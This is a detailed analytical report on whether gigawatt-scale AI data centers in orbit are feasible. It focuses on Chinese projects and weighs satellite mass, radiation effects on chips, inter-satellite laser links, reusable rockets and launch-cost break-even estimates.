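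Small satellites waste mass because each needs its own engines, radios and steering, but large ones put more of the system at risk in a single accident. Another drawback of building one large structure, according to NSDPI, is that very long panels bend and sway when a spacecraft maneuvers. Peng Fujun, chief executive of the Chinese space energy company 轨道星能, said at the forum covered by the China Securities Journal that gigawatt-scale solar panels would require many launches and assembly in orbit. He added that even today's folding panels have many hinges and are not very reliable.

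### Two lighter designs

Two groups of researchers have proposed ways to make a data center much lighter than Turyshev's estimate.

*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes hanging thousands of small computers on long tethers pointing toward the Earth. Gravity pulls harder on the lower end and the upper end tends to swing outward, so each tether stays taut by itself. Because a structure that is always under tension cannot buckle, thin cords can replace heavy beams. The solar panels sit at a slight angle to each other so that the faint pressure of sunlight keeps them facing the Sun.

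Each unit, made up of a computer with its panels and radiator, would supply about 2 kilowatts and weigh about 10 kilograms. At 200 watts per kilogram, a gigawatt system would weigh 5,000 tonnes and need 500,000 units, in 50 chains of 10,000. With the 5-meter spacing that Bargatin and colleagues use in their simulations, each chain would be 50 kilometers long. The longest tether flown so far measured 31.7 kilometers.

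Most of the weight savings come from thin materials. The solar cells are films that convert only about 10 percent of sunlight, so a gigawatt would need about 7 square kilometers of them, but each unit's two panels together weigh only about 2 kilograms. The radiator's weight is a weaker assumption. Its 6 square meters weigh 5 kilograms, or less than one kilogram per square meter, while Turyshev gives a range of 2 to 10. At his middle value of 5, the radiator would weigh 30 kilograms, and the unit would produce 57 watts per kilogram instead of 200. A smaller, hotter radiator could recover part of the difference.

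Gaalema and colleagues combine solar cells, chips and radiator in one panel less than 7 millimeters thick. The solar cells are on the front, and a vapor chamber forms the back. In this flat, sealed container, water evaporates next to the hot chips, condenses in cooler places and returns through a wick. The chamber spreads the heat without pumps, radiates it from the rear and supports the solar cells. Power and heat travel at most about a meter, so the design avoids long cables and coolant pipes.

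A panel of 2.9 square meters would provide one kilowatt for computing. About 16,000 of them would form a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long that would provide 16 megawatts and weigh 150 tonnes. A gigawatt would take 63 such strips. The specific power is about 112 watts per kilogram, although radiators and structure make up three quarters of the panels' mass. The design depends on custom versions of nearly every component, including chips and a type of solar cell still under development.

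| Design | Watts per kilogram | Mass of one gigawatt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chenguang-1 | 15 | 67,000 tonnes | In orbit |
| Starlink V2 mini, in sunlight | 37 | 27,000 tonnes | In orbit, for communications |
| Separate panels and radiators | 17–29 | 34,000–59,000 tonnes | Calculation |
| The same with repair and spares | 13–20 | 50,000–75,000 tonnes | Calculation |
| Combined panels | 112 | 9,000 tonnes | Concept |
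| Tethered chains | 200 | 5,000 tonnes | Concept |

The figures for the two satellites cover their total power, while the others refer mainly to power for computing, so the gap between hardware and concepts is slightly larger than it looks. The two concepts show that a gigawatt system lighter than 50,000 tonnes is physically possible. But the heavier estimates are more realistic for a system due in orbit by 2030, because factories would have to start making the parts within a year or two.

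### The Chinese projects on this scale

At its full size of 2,800 satellites, Star Compute would total 28 megawatts, less than 3 percent of a gigawatt, if each satellite carried a 10-kilowatt computer like Libra's. Each satellite would need about 357 kilowatts for the constellation to reach a gigawatt.

At Libra's efficiency, ADA Space's goal of 1.1 million petaflops would take about 340 megawatts, 12 times the power that 2,800 satellites like Libra would have. More efficient chips could meet the goal with the power those satellites would have, but Star Compute would come near "gigawatt-class" only with larger satellites.

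Zhejiang Lab's goal of 1,000 POPS is much smaller. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 2 POPS with 8-bit numbers, so about 500 of these chips would meet the goal. Some companies run more than 100,000 of them in a single cluster on the ground.

The comparison is rough because it is unclear what precision Zhejiang Lab has in mind. With 16-bit numbers, which are common in training, an H100 reaches only about 1 POPS, so the goal would take about 1,000 chips. Nvidia also advertises almost 4 POPS for 8-bit models in which half the values are zero and the chip can skip them, which would lower the count to about 250. These are all maximum speeds, and real programs run slower.

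The power needed for the goal is just as uncertain. At Chenguang-1's efficiency, the goal would take 250 kilowatts. Meeting it with five hundred H100s would take about 350 kilowatts, not counting the servers around them. Gaalema and colleagues assume a trillion operations per second for each watt, which would put the requirement at one megawatt, a thousandth of a gigawatt. At that rate, a gigawatt would provide one million POPS, rather than the four million it would provide at Chenguang-1's efficiency.

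The panel calculation also helps clarify Zhongke Tiansuan's confusing figures. With Turyshev's losses, its one-square-kilometer solar array would deliver about 180 megawatts to the chips, roughly consistent with the stated power of more than 100 megawatts. At Turyshev's assumed weight per square meter, the array alone would weigh about 3,000 tonnes, about seven times as much as the International Space Station.

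Orbital Chenguang's first constellation, at 200 kilowatts, would have a five-thousandth of the power of one of its planned gigawatt centers. Turyshev recommends growing in tenfold steps, from one megawatt to 10, 100 and 1,000, and taking each step only after the previous system has proved reliable. The chips in his one-megawatt system would first be replaced in its third to fifth year, so an operator who launched one in early 2027 would probably not finish the first step before 2030. A company willing to accept more failures could go faster, but China would be starting from about 10 kilowatts, a hundredth of Turyshev's first step.

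The 16 centers in the Beijing plan would need about 90 square kilometers of solar panels in Turyshev's base case. They would weigh between 540,000 and 940,000 tonnes.

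## Chips and data links, and which AI work suits orbit

Solar panels and radiators account for most of the mass of a gigawatt data center in orbit, but its chips and the links between them determine what it could do. Both pose more problems in orbit, because radiation interferes with the chips and lasers have to replace many of the short cables that connect chips on the ground.

### How radiation harms chips

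The atmosphere blocks most radiation from space. Zhang Yalin, founder and chief operating officer of the AI chipmaker Enflame, said at the July 2026 roundtable that Yicai covered that chips in orbit receive tens to hundreds of times as much radiation as chips on the ground. This radiation is mainly fast protons and cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from beyond the solar system.

A particle that passes through a chip leaves a trail of electric charge, which can turn a stored 0 into a 1. Such a bit flip does no lasting damage to the chip. Nobody will notice a flip in the last digit of one parameter in a large model, but a flip in an instruction may crash the computer. A flip during a calculation can also produce a wrong result without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.

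More rarely, a particle opens a path for a large current that burns out the chip unless a circuit cuts the power in time. AI chips are difficult to protect this way because they already draw so much current that the extra is hard to detect.

Radiation also slowly damages chips. Charge builds up in a chip's insulating layers over the years, until its transistors no longer switch properly. Engineers measure the total dose in rads, a unit of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of material.

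### Google's radiation test

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published the first radiation test of a high-end AI chip. They ran AI programs on Google's Trillium TPU and its host server while exposing both to a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. They estimate that a chip in a dawn-dusk orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, would receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad in a five-year mission.

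The high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and holds the model's parameters, was the first part to show problems. They began at 2,000 rad, or about 13 years' worth of radiation in orbit. Everything else still worked at 15,000 rad, the highest dose in the test. Total radiation dose therefore seems unlikely to end a well-shielded satellite's working life.

Bit flips happen much sooner. At 150 rad a year, the measured rates give these average intervals:

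| Fault | Dose per event | Interval in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error in one AI chip | 17 rad | 6 weeks |
| Memory error that one AI chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rad | 3.5 months |
| Crash caused by the host server's memory | 400 rad | 2.7 years |
| Crash caused by the host server's processor | 450 rad | 3 years |
| Crash of one AI chip | 5,000 rad | 33 years |

These rates are probably acceptable for inference. A chip that answers one request per second would corrupt about one answer in 3 million, far less often than language models make mistakes on their own.

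Training is more vulnerable because the chips share their results, so one wrong number can spread to every copy of the model. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have a silent error about every six minutes. Most would do no harm, since training averages many imprecise calculations, but a large enough error could spoil a run. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs further study.

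ADA Space's 45-minute training run was probably too short for radiation to matter, so it doesn't show how radiation would affect longer runs. At Google's rate, even 100 chips would have less than a one in ten chance of a silent error in 45 minutes.

The Google test also used only protons. Cosmic rays include heavier nuclei, which are rarer but leave much more charge in a chip and are more likely to destroy it, so the test is better evidence on bit flips than on sudden failures. *Space-CIM* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100 has run jobs in orbit, such as training the small language model nanoGPT, but one chip is too few to estimate a failure rate.

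### What protection costs

Shielding adds weight. A layer of aluminum 10 mm thick weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so a box half a meter on each side would need about 40 kilograms. For a 10-kilowatt computer, that is 4 kilograms per kilowatt, compared with Turyshev's 34 to 59 for the whole satellite. Each further increase in thickness helps less, because the fastest particles go through anyway and can knock loose a shower of others.

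Error-correcting memory stores extra bits, typically eight for every 64, which allow it to repair one flipped bit and detect two. The computer also has to read through its memory regularly to repair flips before they accumulate. These measures protect stored numbers but not calculations. In Google's test, some results were wrong even though the memory had reported no error.

Redundant computation can catch those errors. Two chips can do the same calculation and compare results, which halves the useful work per watt. With three chips, the satellite can use the result that at least two of them produce, but this takes three times the power. Doing this for every calculation would take too much power for most operators, so Li and colleagues recommend it only for critical ones. For the rest, they suggest checking whether outputs are plausible and saving progress regularly. They would also adjust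 these measures to the risk in each part of the orbit. For example, a satellite could save its work more often over the South Atlantic, where the belt of trapped protons comes closest to Earth.

Manufacturers can also harden a chip by changing its materials or circuits. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, a study from Eindhoven University of Technology, van Berkel (2026) writes that hardened chips are expensive, slower and several manufacturing generations behind, and concludes that they are not an option for affordable AI computing in orbit. SpaceX uses hardened chips in its Starlink satellites, but not to run large AI models. A sensible compromise, close to what Li and colleagues propose, is to harden the parts that must not fail, such as the power and steering controls, and to use ordinary AI chips that can restart after an error.

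### Chinese chips and export controls

Chinese operators have published more about the speed of their computers than about the chips inside them. Chenguang-1's eight chips each perform about 3 POPS on 4-bit numbers, and one of the satellites launched with it carries Chinese-made GPUs.

The older ADA Space computers may contain American chips. They are rated at 248 and 744 TOPS. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin Industrial, a small module for robots and vehicles, is also rated at 248 TOPS, and 744 is exactly three times that. The match could be a coincidence. ADA Space presents the computers as its own designs, but it could have designed them around another company's chips.

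At the roundtable, Zhang Yalin said that chips made with finer manufacturing processes tend to be more vulnerable to radiation. Smaller transistors hold less charge, so a weaker particle can flip them. If he is right, Chinese chipmakers, which mostly use older processes than Nvidia does, might have a small advantage in orbit. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that sensitivity has historically fallen as processes became finer, and that this trend ends only beyond the 5-nanometer generation. Both can be right if Zhang Yalin meant the newest processes. In that case, an older chip is not necessarily more resistant to radiation, and it does less computation per watt.

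That matters because, since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines for making them. The US government has changed the limits several times and has allowed some weaker chips through. It has also long restricted exports of radiation-hardened chips to China.

On the ground, a Chinese company can make up for less efficient chips by using more of them and buying more electricity. In orbit, every additional kilowatt needs its own panels and radiators, so a chip that does half as much work per watt roughly doubles the mass that rockets have to lift for the same job. The controls are therefore probably a greater handicap for an orbital data center than for one on the ground. They might not prevent CASC from reaching its target, though, because CASC stated the target in watts rather than computing output.

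### Nvidia's space platform

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for orbital data centers that it is designing with SpaceX. It has 72 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, the same as a full rack on the ground, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). Nvidia wants to reduce the mass and volume to a third of the rack's, partly by connecting the modules through a circuit board instead of cables. It is aiming for a launch in 2027.

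Those savings apply only to the computer. Nvidia leaves the spacecraft, solar panels, cooling, communications and launch to its partners. SpaceX intends to put about 72 Nvidia chips on each of its AI1 satellites, with up to 175 kilowatts for computing, according to Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*.

Nvidia expects Kyber Galaxy to provide up to 3.6 exaflops (3,600 petaflops) per satellite on 4-bit numbers. Chenguang-1 has 25 POPS, also measured in 4-bit operations, so one Kyber Galaxy would match about 144 such satellites. It would also do roughly five to seven times as much work per watt, depending on whether AI1 uses 175 kilowatts or the 120 kilowatts given in an earlier report. Part of that gap exists because Chenguang-1's per-watt figure covers the power of the whole satellite.

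The comparison is between a satellite in orbit and a design. GeekRadar points out that 3.6 exaflops is a peak figure and that Nvidia has published no sustained result. Nvidia's technical notes describe how the system recovers after a particle disrupts it, but customers care about how often that would happen. Still, ADA Space plans similar computing power for its satellites, with 2,500 petaflops on each of the 400 meant for training. The export controls would probably force it to build them without Nvidia's Rubin chips.

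### Why training needs so much traffic

Nvidia and SpaceX present Kyber Galaxy as a system for inference, largely because of the network. A satellite that can hold a whole model can answer requests without exchanging data with its neighbors. A trillion-parameter model stored as 4-bit numbers takes up about 500 gigabytes, which a rack of modern GPUs can easily hold. Van Berkel calculates that inference on a single satellite would perform like inference on a single rack on the ground, because memory speed is the limit in both cases. Gaalema and colleagues design their panels on the same principle. Neighboring chips are half a meter apart, and copper wires rather than lasers carry 800 gigabits per second between them.

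Training a large model takes thousands of racks. In the usual method, each rack holds a full copy of the model and uses its own share of the text to calculate how every parameter should change. All the racks then have to average these changes before the next step, or their copies would no longer match.

Van Berkel estimates the communication load of this averaging for a model with a trillion parameters on hardware that draws about a gigawatt. He compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites arranged in a flat grid or a cube and connected by 100-gigabit-per-second laser links like Starlink's. His main measure is bisection bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass each second from one half of the machine to the other. The averaging involves about 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes per step.

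| | Ground | Flat grid | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection bandwidth, terabytes per second | 28,800 | 2.25 | 10 |
| Time to move 12 terabytes | 0.4 milliseconds | 5.3 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Delay across the network, microseconds | 4 | 1,800 | 600 |

Each step processes about a million tokens at six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^18 operations in total. These take 3 milliseconds at the 2,000 exaflops that van Berkel expects from the ground system in practice. The network on the ground keeps up easily, but in orbit the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting, and training would be about 400 times slower in the cube and 1,800 times slower in the flat grid.

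Van Berkel calls his model crude, and some of its assumptions are unfavorable to orbit. It assumes a million tokens per training step, but developers often process more. Meta used up to 16 million for its largest Llama 3 model, which would cut the slowdown by a factor of 16. Researchers have also developed methods in which groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before averaging their results, though it is uncertain how well these would work at this scale. The most important assumption is the speed of the lasers, because van Berkel places the satellites only a few hundred meters apart but gives them links designed for thousands of kilometers.

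### Flying close together

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues designed Suncatcher to use much faster links of about 10 terabits per second. A laser beam spreads as it travels. After 5,000 km it is at least 190 meters wide, and a receiver with a 10-centimeter telescope collects less than two millionths of a watt. The fast transceivers in ground data centers need more than a hundred times as much light. Over long distances, the light collected falls with the square of the distance, so the satellites can get enough by flying closer together.

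At distances up to about 300 km, one beam could carry 24 colors of light at 400 gigabits per second each, for a total of 9.6 terabits per second. At about a kilometer, the beams stay narrow enough for several to fit side by side in the same telescope, each carrying its own data. In the lab, the Google team sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a short gap.

The satellites can stay together without constantly firing their engines. Each follows a slightly different orbit with the same period, so over one trip around the Earth they circle the center of the cluster and return to their places. The Earth's bulge slowly distorts the pattern, but the team found that a small change in the cluster's shape keeps the drift below 3 meters per second per year for each kilometer from the center.

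The number of satellites that fit in a cluster grows with the square of its radius. At Google's spacing of 81 satellites within a 1 km radius, a one-gigawatt cluster of 10,000 satellites would need a radius of about 11 km. Van Berkel warns that thousands of satellites would have to steer tens of thousands of laser beams at once, and that debris from one broken satellite could hit its neighbors.

In his model, links of 10 terabits per second would reduce the slowdown to about 4 times for the cube and 18 times for the flat grid. If each training step also processed 16 million tokens, bandwidth would hardly limit training. Van Berkel still thinks it is optimistic to expect affordable training of the largest models in orbit even within ten years, partly because the delays would remain. His calculation is stronger evidence against training on today's satellites than against training on a working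 Suncatcher cluster. But Chinese projects would have to build such a cluster first, and the laser links on the first Three-Body satellites carry at most 100 gigabits per second. Hu Chengcai, chief technology officer of the Chinese laser company 蓝星光域, told the forum covered by the China Securities Journal that the links must align spots of light micrometers across between fast-moving satellites.

### Reaching the ground

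Training puts less strain on the connection to Earth. The 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3 would take up roughly 150 terabytes as text. NASA's TBIRD experiment sent data from low orbit to the ground by laser at 200 gigabits per second in 2023. A laser sending data up at the same speed could transfer all of that text in under two hours of clear contact. A radio link of 100 megabits per second would need more than four months of continuous contact, so a satellite that passes over a ground station for only a few minutes at a time would take many years.

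Sending text answers takes very little bandwidth. A satellite that produced a million tokens per second would send only about 32 megabits per second. But a user who wants a quick answer needs other satellites to relay the data whenever the computing satellite is out of range.

Weiss and colleagues simulated such a network, with 200 satellites at an altitude of 600 km connected by laser links that each carry 100 gigabits per second. Data took an average of 63 milliseconds to travel between two satellites, and 122 milliseconds at worst. That is too slow for training, which requires constant exchanges of data, but a person chatting with a language model would hardly notice the delay. The simulation left out congestion, so delays on a busy network could be longer.

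SpaceX can send results from its computing satellites through Starlink, which has more than 10,000 satellites. Li Ye of the Shanghai Industrial Technology Innovation Promotion Association told the Yicai roundtable that China occupies only hundreds of positions in low orbit. Until China's communications constellations grow, its computing satellites will need their own relays or more ground stations.

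### Chips that nobody can replace

AI chips fail fairly often even in good conditions. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faults in the chips or their memory caused about half of them. Many of those faults needed only a restart, and technicians on the ground can replace a chip that has failed permanently.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider spare chips the simplest way to deal with chip failures in orbit. If 5 percent of chips failed permanently each year, 77 percent would still work after five years. To have full computing power at that point, an operator would have to launch 29 percent more chips than it needed at the start. The 5 percent is an example, since nobody has run enough AI chips in orbit to know the real rate. Spares add little weight, because a chip that is switched off needs no solar panels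 or radiators, but China would have to obtain more chips.

Spare chips don't help if the parts around them fail. A broken pump could idle all 72 GPUs on an AI1 satellite that has no backup pump. Van Berkel and the Google team both assume that satellites last about five years. A constellation of 8,000 would then need 1,600 replacements a year, or more than four a day, to stay the same size.

### Which work fits orbit best

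Filtering satellite images is the AI work best suited to orbit. The data is already in space, the results are small, and one modest computer can do the work. An undetected bit flip might spoil one image, which the satellite can usually take again. Processing in orbit is most useful when time matters. Xie Hongjun of the rocket maker i-Space told the roundtable that a radar satellite with its own computer could detect ground movement and warn of a landslide hours earlier than one that first sends its raw data down. Nvidia offers its small Jetson modules for this kind of work, so it doesn't require anything like Kyber Galaxy.

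Inference for remote users ranks second, far behind the first. A satellite could relay each request to a data center on the ground instead of computing the answer itself, as it could for ADA Space's robots. If relaying takes about as long as it did in Weiss and colleagues' simulation, computing in orbit would save perhaps a tenth of a second on an answer that takes several seconds to write. Computing in orbit is more useful when a disaster has cut off the ground stations or data centers.

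Bulk inference means large volumes of work with no urgent deadline, such as summarizing documents or labeling pictures. It is technically easier than serving remote users, because the jobs can wait for a ground station or for a satellite to cool down. It ranks third because customers benefit from running it in space only if it costs less there. But it is the only one of these three uses that could plausibly use a gigawatt of power, so CASC's target depends heavily on it.

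Training large models is the least suited to orbit, since it combines the heaviest traffic between chips with the greatest sensitivity to silent errors. China Mobile, a state-owned company with one of the world's largest computing networks, presented a plan in June 2026 that would keep both training and inference for large models in data centers on the ground. Satellites would process raw data from space and serve places that ground networks don't reach. Smaller training jobs are more promising, since a satellite that adapts a model to its own images can do all the work on board and use the result immediately.

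## Whether computing in orbit can become cheap enough

Most customers have no reason to send ordinary AI work to orbit unless it costs less there than on the ground. The argument that it will cost less depends on four premises, all of which have to hold: sunlight in orbit is nearly constant, launch prices will fall steeply, factories can mass-produce satellites, and customers will pay for the computing. Low launch prices wouldn't be enough, for example, if the satellites were too expensive or sat idle.

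### What orbit could save

Van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt data center on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run.

| Item | Billion dollars | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 12–20 | Still needed |
| Electrical infrastructure | 14–18 | Solar panels replace it |
| Cooling | 5–10 | Radiators replace it |
| Land and construction | 7–12 | Not needed |
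| Networking | 1–2 | Still needed, partly as laser links |
| Water and other utilities | 0.5–1 | Not needed |
| Energy, each year | 0.6 | Free |

An operator in orbit would still have to buy the chips, but it would avoid about $27 billion to $41 billion of other construction costs, plus the electricity bill. To save money, it would have to build and launch the satellites that carry the chips for less than those combined costs.

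Any saving may be smaller than these figures suggest. Van Berkel puts computing hardware at 35 to 40 percent of construction costs, but Epoch AI, a research organization whose analysis he draws on, puts servers at 60 percent of the total cost of owning such a data center. The two shares measure different things, but the more of the cost goes to chips, the less orbit can save.

### Free electricity is a small part of the cost

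The premise about sunlight is correct for dawn-dusk orbits. At 550 km, a satellite in an orbit less tilted toward the poles can spend up to 36 minutes of every 95 in the dark, according to Turyshev. Goldman (2026), in *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space*, reports the objection that satellites would have to carry large batteries because AI chips need steady power. Dawn-dusk orbits remove most of that need, although satellites would still need some batteries to cover sudden peaks in the chips' demand.

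But those orbits are harder to reach. They pass near the poles, so the Earth's rotation doesn't help a rocket reach them, and they are higher than the orbits manufacturers usually use to state a rocket's capacity. The Long March 12B, a new CASC rocket, can lift about 20 tonnes to a low orbit at 200 km but only about 12 tonnes to a near-polar one at 500 km. The same satellites would therefore need about two thirds more launches.

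Free electricity from constant sunlight would also save too little, on its own, to justify the expense of going to orbit. Over a satellite's five-year life, a gigawatt data center on the ground would spend about $3 billion on energy, less than a tenth of its construction cost in most of van Berkel's range.

A company facing a wait of several years for a grid connection might pay extra for computing in orbit if the satellites were ready sooner. Turyshev estimates that American data centers will need an additional 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts of average power every year until 2028, and he argues that grid connections and equipment often hold them back more than a lack of energy.

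### China's first recovered rockets

China made a record 93 launches in 2025 but did not recover the first stage of any orbital rocket. The first stage is the largest part of a rocket. It lifts the rocket through the thick lower atmosphere and normally falls back to Earth as scrap. In December 2025, the private company LandSpace tried to land the first stage of its Zhuque-3, and CASC tried to land that of its Long March 12A. Both attempts failed, as Wicho (2025) reported in *Fallan los intentos de recuperación de las primeras etapas*.

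CASC recovered the first stage of the Long March 10B on the rocket's first flight, on 10 July 2026. The stage came down vertically over the South China Sea, and a net on a platform more than 300 km from the launch site caught it, according to Global Times' *China enters rocket recovery era as experts highlight breakthroughs* (2026).

The stage has hooks where an American Falcon 9 has landing legs. As it descends, trolleys on the recovery ship move tensioned wires beneath it, and the hooks catch them, much as a jet catches a cable on an aircraft carrier. Without legs the stage is lighter, so the rocket can carry more, and a wide net allows a less accurate landing. In *China’s long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone*, Billings (2026) sees the smooth recovery as one way China has gone beyond its Western competitors, although SpaceX and Blue Origin had already recovered orbital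 first stages.

LandSpace followed on 19 August 2026, when the first stage of its second Zhuque-3 landed on legs in Gansu province, northwest China. The stage was still flying faster than sound at low altitude and had only one chance to land, the rocket's chief commander said in Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). One success with each method shows that both work, but is little evidence of how often they will succeed.

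Other Chinese rockets are less advanced. The Long March 12B reached orbit on its first flight on 1 June 2026, carrying satellites for the Qianfan broadband constellation, but CASC did not try to land the first stage, according to Space Daily's *In June 2026, China rolled its brand-new Long March 12B* (2026). Pallas-1, which the private company Galactic Energy wants to make reusable, also reached orbit for the first time in 2026.

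Recovering a rocket stage saves money only once the stage flies again. Wall (2026) reported in *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch for 1st time* that China planned to relaunch the Long March 10B stage by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, neither that stage nor the one from Zhuque-3 appears to have flown again. SpaceX took 15 months to get from its first Falcon 9 landing to its first reflight, so this wait isn't long by historical standards.

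### How many launches a gigawatt would take

Satellites with a total power of one gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes at 100 watts per kilogram, or 50,000 tonnes at 20 watts per kilogram. The payload capacities below are for low orbits and, except for the Long March 9's, are based on the operator recovering the first stage.

| Rocket | Capacity, tonnes | Launches for 10,000 tonnes | Launches for 50,000 tonnes | Status in early December 2026 |
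|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long March 10B | 16 | 625 | 3,125 | One flight, stage recovered |
| Long March 12B | 12 | 830 | 4,170 | One flight, no landing attempt |
| Zhuque-3 | 8 | 1,250 | 6,250 | Two flights, one stage recovered |
| Long March 12A | 6 | 1,670 | 8,330 | One flight, stage lost |
| Zhuque-3E | 18.3 | 550 | 2,730 | In development |
| Long March 9 | 150 | 67 | 330 | In development |

If every Chinese launch used a Long March 10B and carried only computing satellites, lifting 10,000 tonnes would take almost seven years at the country's 2025 launch rate, and lifting 50,000 tonnes would take 34 years. It would take longer to lift them to an orbit at 900 km, because the rocket can carry only about 11 tonnes that high. China would then need about 910 launches for 10,000 tonnes and 4,550 for 50,000. A dawn-dusk orbit at that height would reduce the rocket's capacity further.

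China would have to launch about 210 of these rockets a year to put 10,000 tonnes into orbit between 2028 and 2030. SpaceX launched 12 to 16 Falcons a month in 2025, van Berkel reports, or at most about 190 a year, and that was ten years after its first landing. China can learn from SpaceX and has several companies building reusable rockets, so it may well reach that rate in less than ten years. But it would have to exceed it within about four, while also launching its communications constellations.

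Larger rockets are the best answer to this objection. Van Berkel calculates that about 50 launches of SpaceX's Starship could lift 10,000 tonnes, assuming 200 tonnes per launch. China's Long March 9 would carry nearly as much per launch, but it has not flown.

The launches would also have to continue after the system was complete. If satellites last five years, a 10,000-tonne constellation needs 2,000 tonnes of replacements every year. Launching them would take 125 Long March 10B flights a year, more than China's total number of launches in 2025.

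### From $3,000 a kilogram to $200

Launching a kilogram costs about 50,000 to 100,000 yuan ($7,400 to $14,800) in China, according to the China Securities Journal, and about $3,000 on SpaceX's Falcon 9, according to Zhang. The near-term target for China's next reusable rockets is about 20,000 yuan ($2,960), which would roughly match SpaceX's current price. Zhang reports that several institutions consider about $200 per kilogram the threshold for widespread commercial computing in space. Many expect launch costs to reach that level between 2030 and 2035.

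| Price per kilogram | Launch bill for 10,000 tonnes | Launch bill for 50,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| $7,400–14,800 (China in 2026) | $74–148 billion | $370–740 billion |
| $3,000 (Falcon 9) | $30 billion | $150 billion |
| $200 (threshold) | $2 billion | $10 billion |

At $200 per kilogram, launching 10,000 tonnes would cost less than five years of electricity for a gigawatt data center on the ground. At $3,000 per kilogram, the launch would use up most or all of the possible saving on construction, even without counting the cost of the satellites. The heavier system would be too expensive to launch at that price.

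Reusing first stages alone cannot bring China to $200. LandSpace estimates that the first stage makes up about 70 percent of a rocket's cost and fuel only 1 to 3 percent of the cost of a launch, according to Global Times' *Zhuque-3 Y2 landmark recovery test marks China’s dual-track reusable rocket development* (2026). If a rocket costs 100 units and its 70-unit first stage flies ten times without repairs, each launch costs 7 units for the first stage and 30 for the rest, or 37 in total.

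The cost per kilogram falls by less than that, because the first stage has to keep some fuel for landing. Zhuque-3 can lift 11.8 tonnes if LandSpace discards the first stage, but only 8 tonnes if the company recovers it. Flying the same first stage ten times would therefore cut the cost per kilogram by about 45 percent, and an unlimited number of flights would cut it by only 56 percent. A 56 percent cut from 50,000 yuan leaves 22,000 yuan, which is close to China's near-term target but far above the $200 threshold, or about 1,350 yuan.

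To reach $200, a rocket would have to reuse its upper stage as well, and probably be much larger. SpaceX is ahead in both reuse and size. It put Starship into orbit in September 2026 and caught a returning upper stage for the first time in November. That makes $200 in the early 2030s more plausible than it was a year ago, but mainly for SpaceX. American export rules effectively bar Chinese satellites from American rockets, so CASC would need a fully reusable Chinese rocket.

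Low launch prices can also be misleading, because Chinese space companies often receive subsidies, tax incentives and investment from provincial governments (Zitelmann, 2026, *China has 400 private space companies. The West is barely paying attention*). A subsidy could lower the price a satellite operator pays for a launch without lowering what the launch costs the country.

### Two estimates of the break-even point

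Turyshev and van Berkel both compare the cost of computing in orbit with the cost on the ground, leaving out chips, which an operator needs in either place. They reach different conclusions mostly because they make different assumptions about the satellites.

Turyshev asks how much an operator could afford to pay for each kilogram in orbit. His condition for competing with data centers on the ground is:

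(L + B) × m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_ground

L is the launch price per kilogram, B is the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, and m is the satellite's mass in kilograms per kilowatt delivered to the chips. C_link and C_ops are the costs per kilowatt of communicating with the ground and running the system. C_ground is the cost per kilowatt of the building, power supply and cooling on Earth.

He puts C_ground at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. If satellites weigh 40 kilograms per kilowatt and there are no other costs, launch and construction together could cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on communications and operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram.

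Failures make it lower still. If a fraction λ of the satellites fails each year during a mission of T years, the cost of the computing they actually deliver rises by a factor of:

λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

If 10 percent fail each year for five years, the factor is 1.27, which reduces the limit to about $200 to $790 per kilogram. At the low end, a launch price of $200 per kilogram would leave nothing for building the satellite. If chips on the ground also improve by 20 percent a year while those in orbit stay the same, the factor rises to 1.93. Operators on the ground face some of this penalty too, because their chips also age, but they can replace them without a launch.

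Van Berkel is more optimistic about cost. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, expects satellites to provide 100 kilowatts per ton. Using that figure, Van Berkel calculates that launching a gigawatt at $200 per kilogram would cost $2 billion, which he calls modest next to the price of a data center on the ground. He concludes that inference in orbit looks promising, but that slow links between satellites would make training the largest models cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground.

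| | Turyshev | van Berkel |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite mass per kilowatt | 40 kg | 10 kg |
| Mass of one gigawatt | 40,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| Launch at $200 per kilogram | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Cost of building satellites | Included | Not estimated |
| Failures and aging chips | Included | Not estimated |
| Slow links between satellites | Not estimated | Included |

A satellite's mass per kilowatt makes the biggest difference. At van Berkel's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, launch and construction together could cost $1,000 to $4,000 per kilogram and still meet Turyshev's condition. Even today's Falcon 9 price might then be low enough to compete with the most expensive data centers on the ground. Halving the mass per kilowatt helps as much as halving the cost of both launching and building each kilogram.

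Turyshev's figure is closer to existing hardware. Van Berkel lists SpaceX's Starlink V3 communications satellites at 2,000 kilograms and 100 kilowatts, or 20 kilograms per kilowatt. That is twice the mass per kilowatt he uses to calculate launch costs, and those satellites don't have to cool 100 kilowatts of AI chips.

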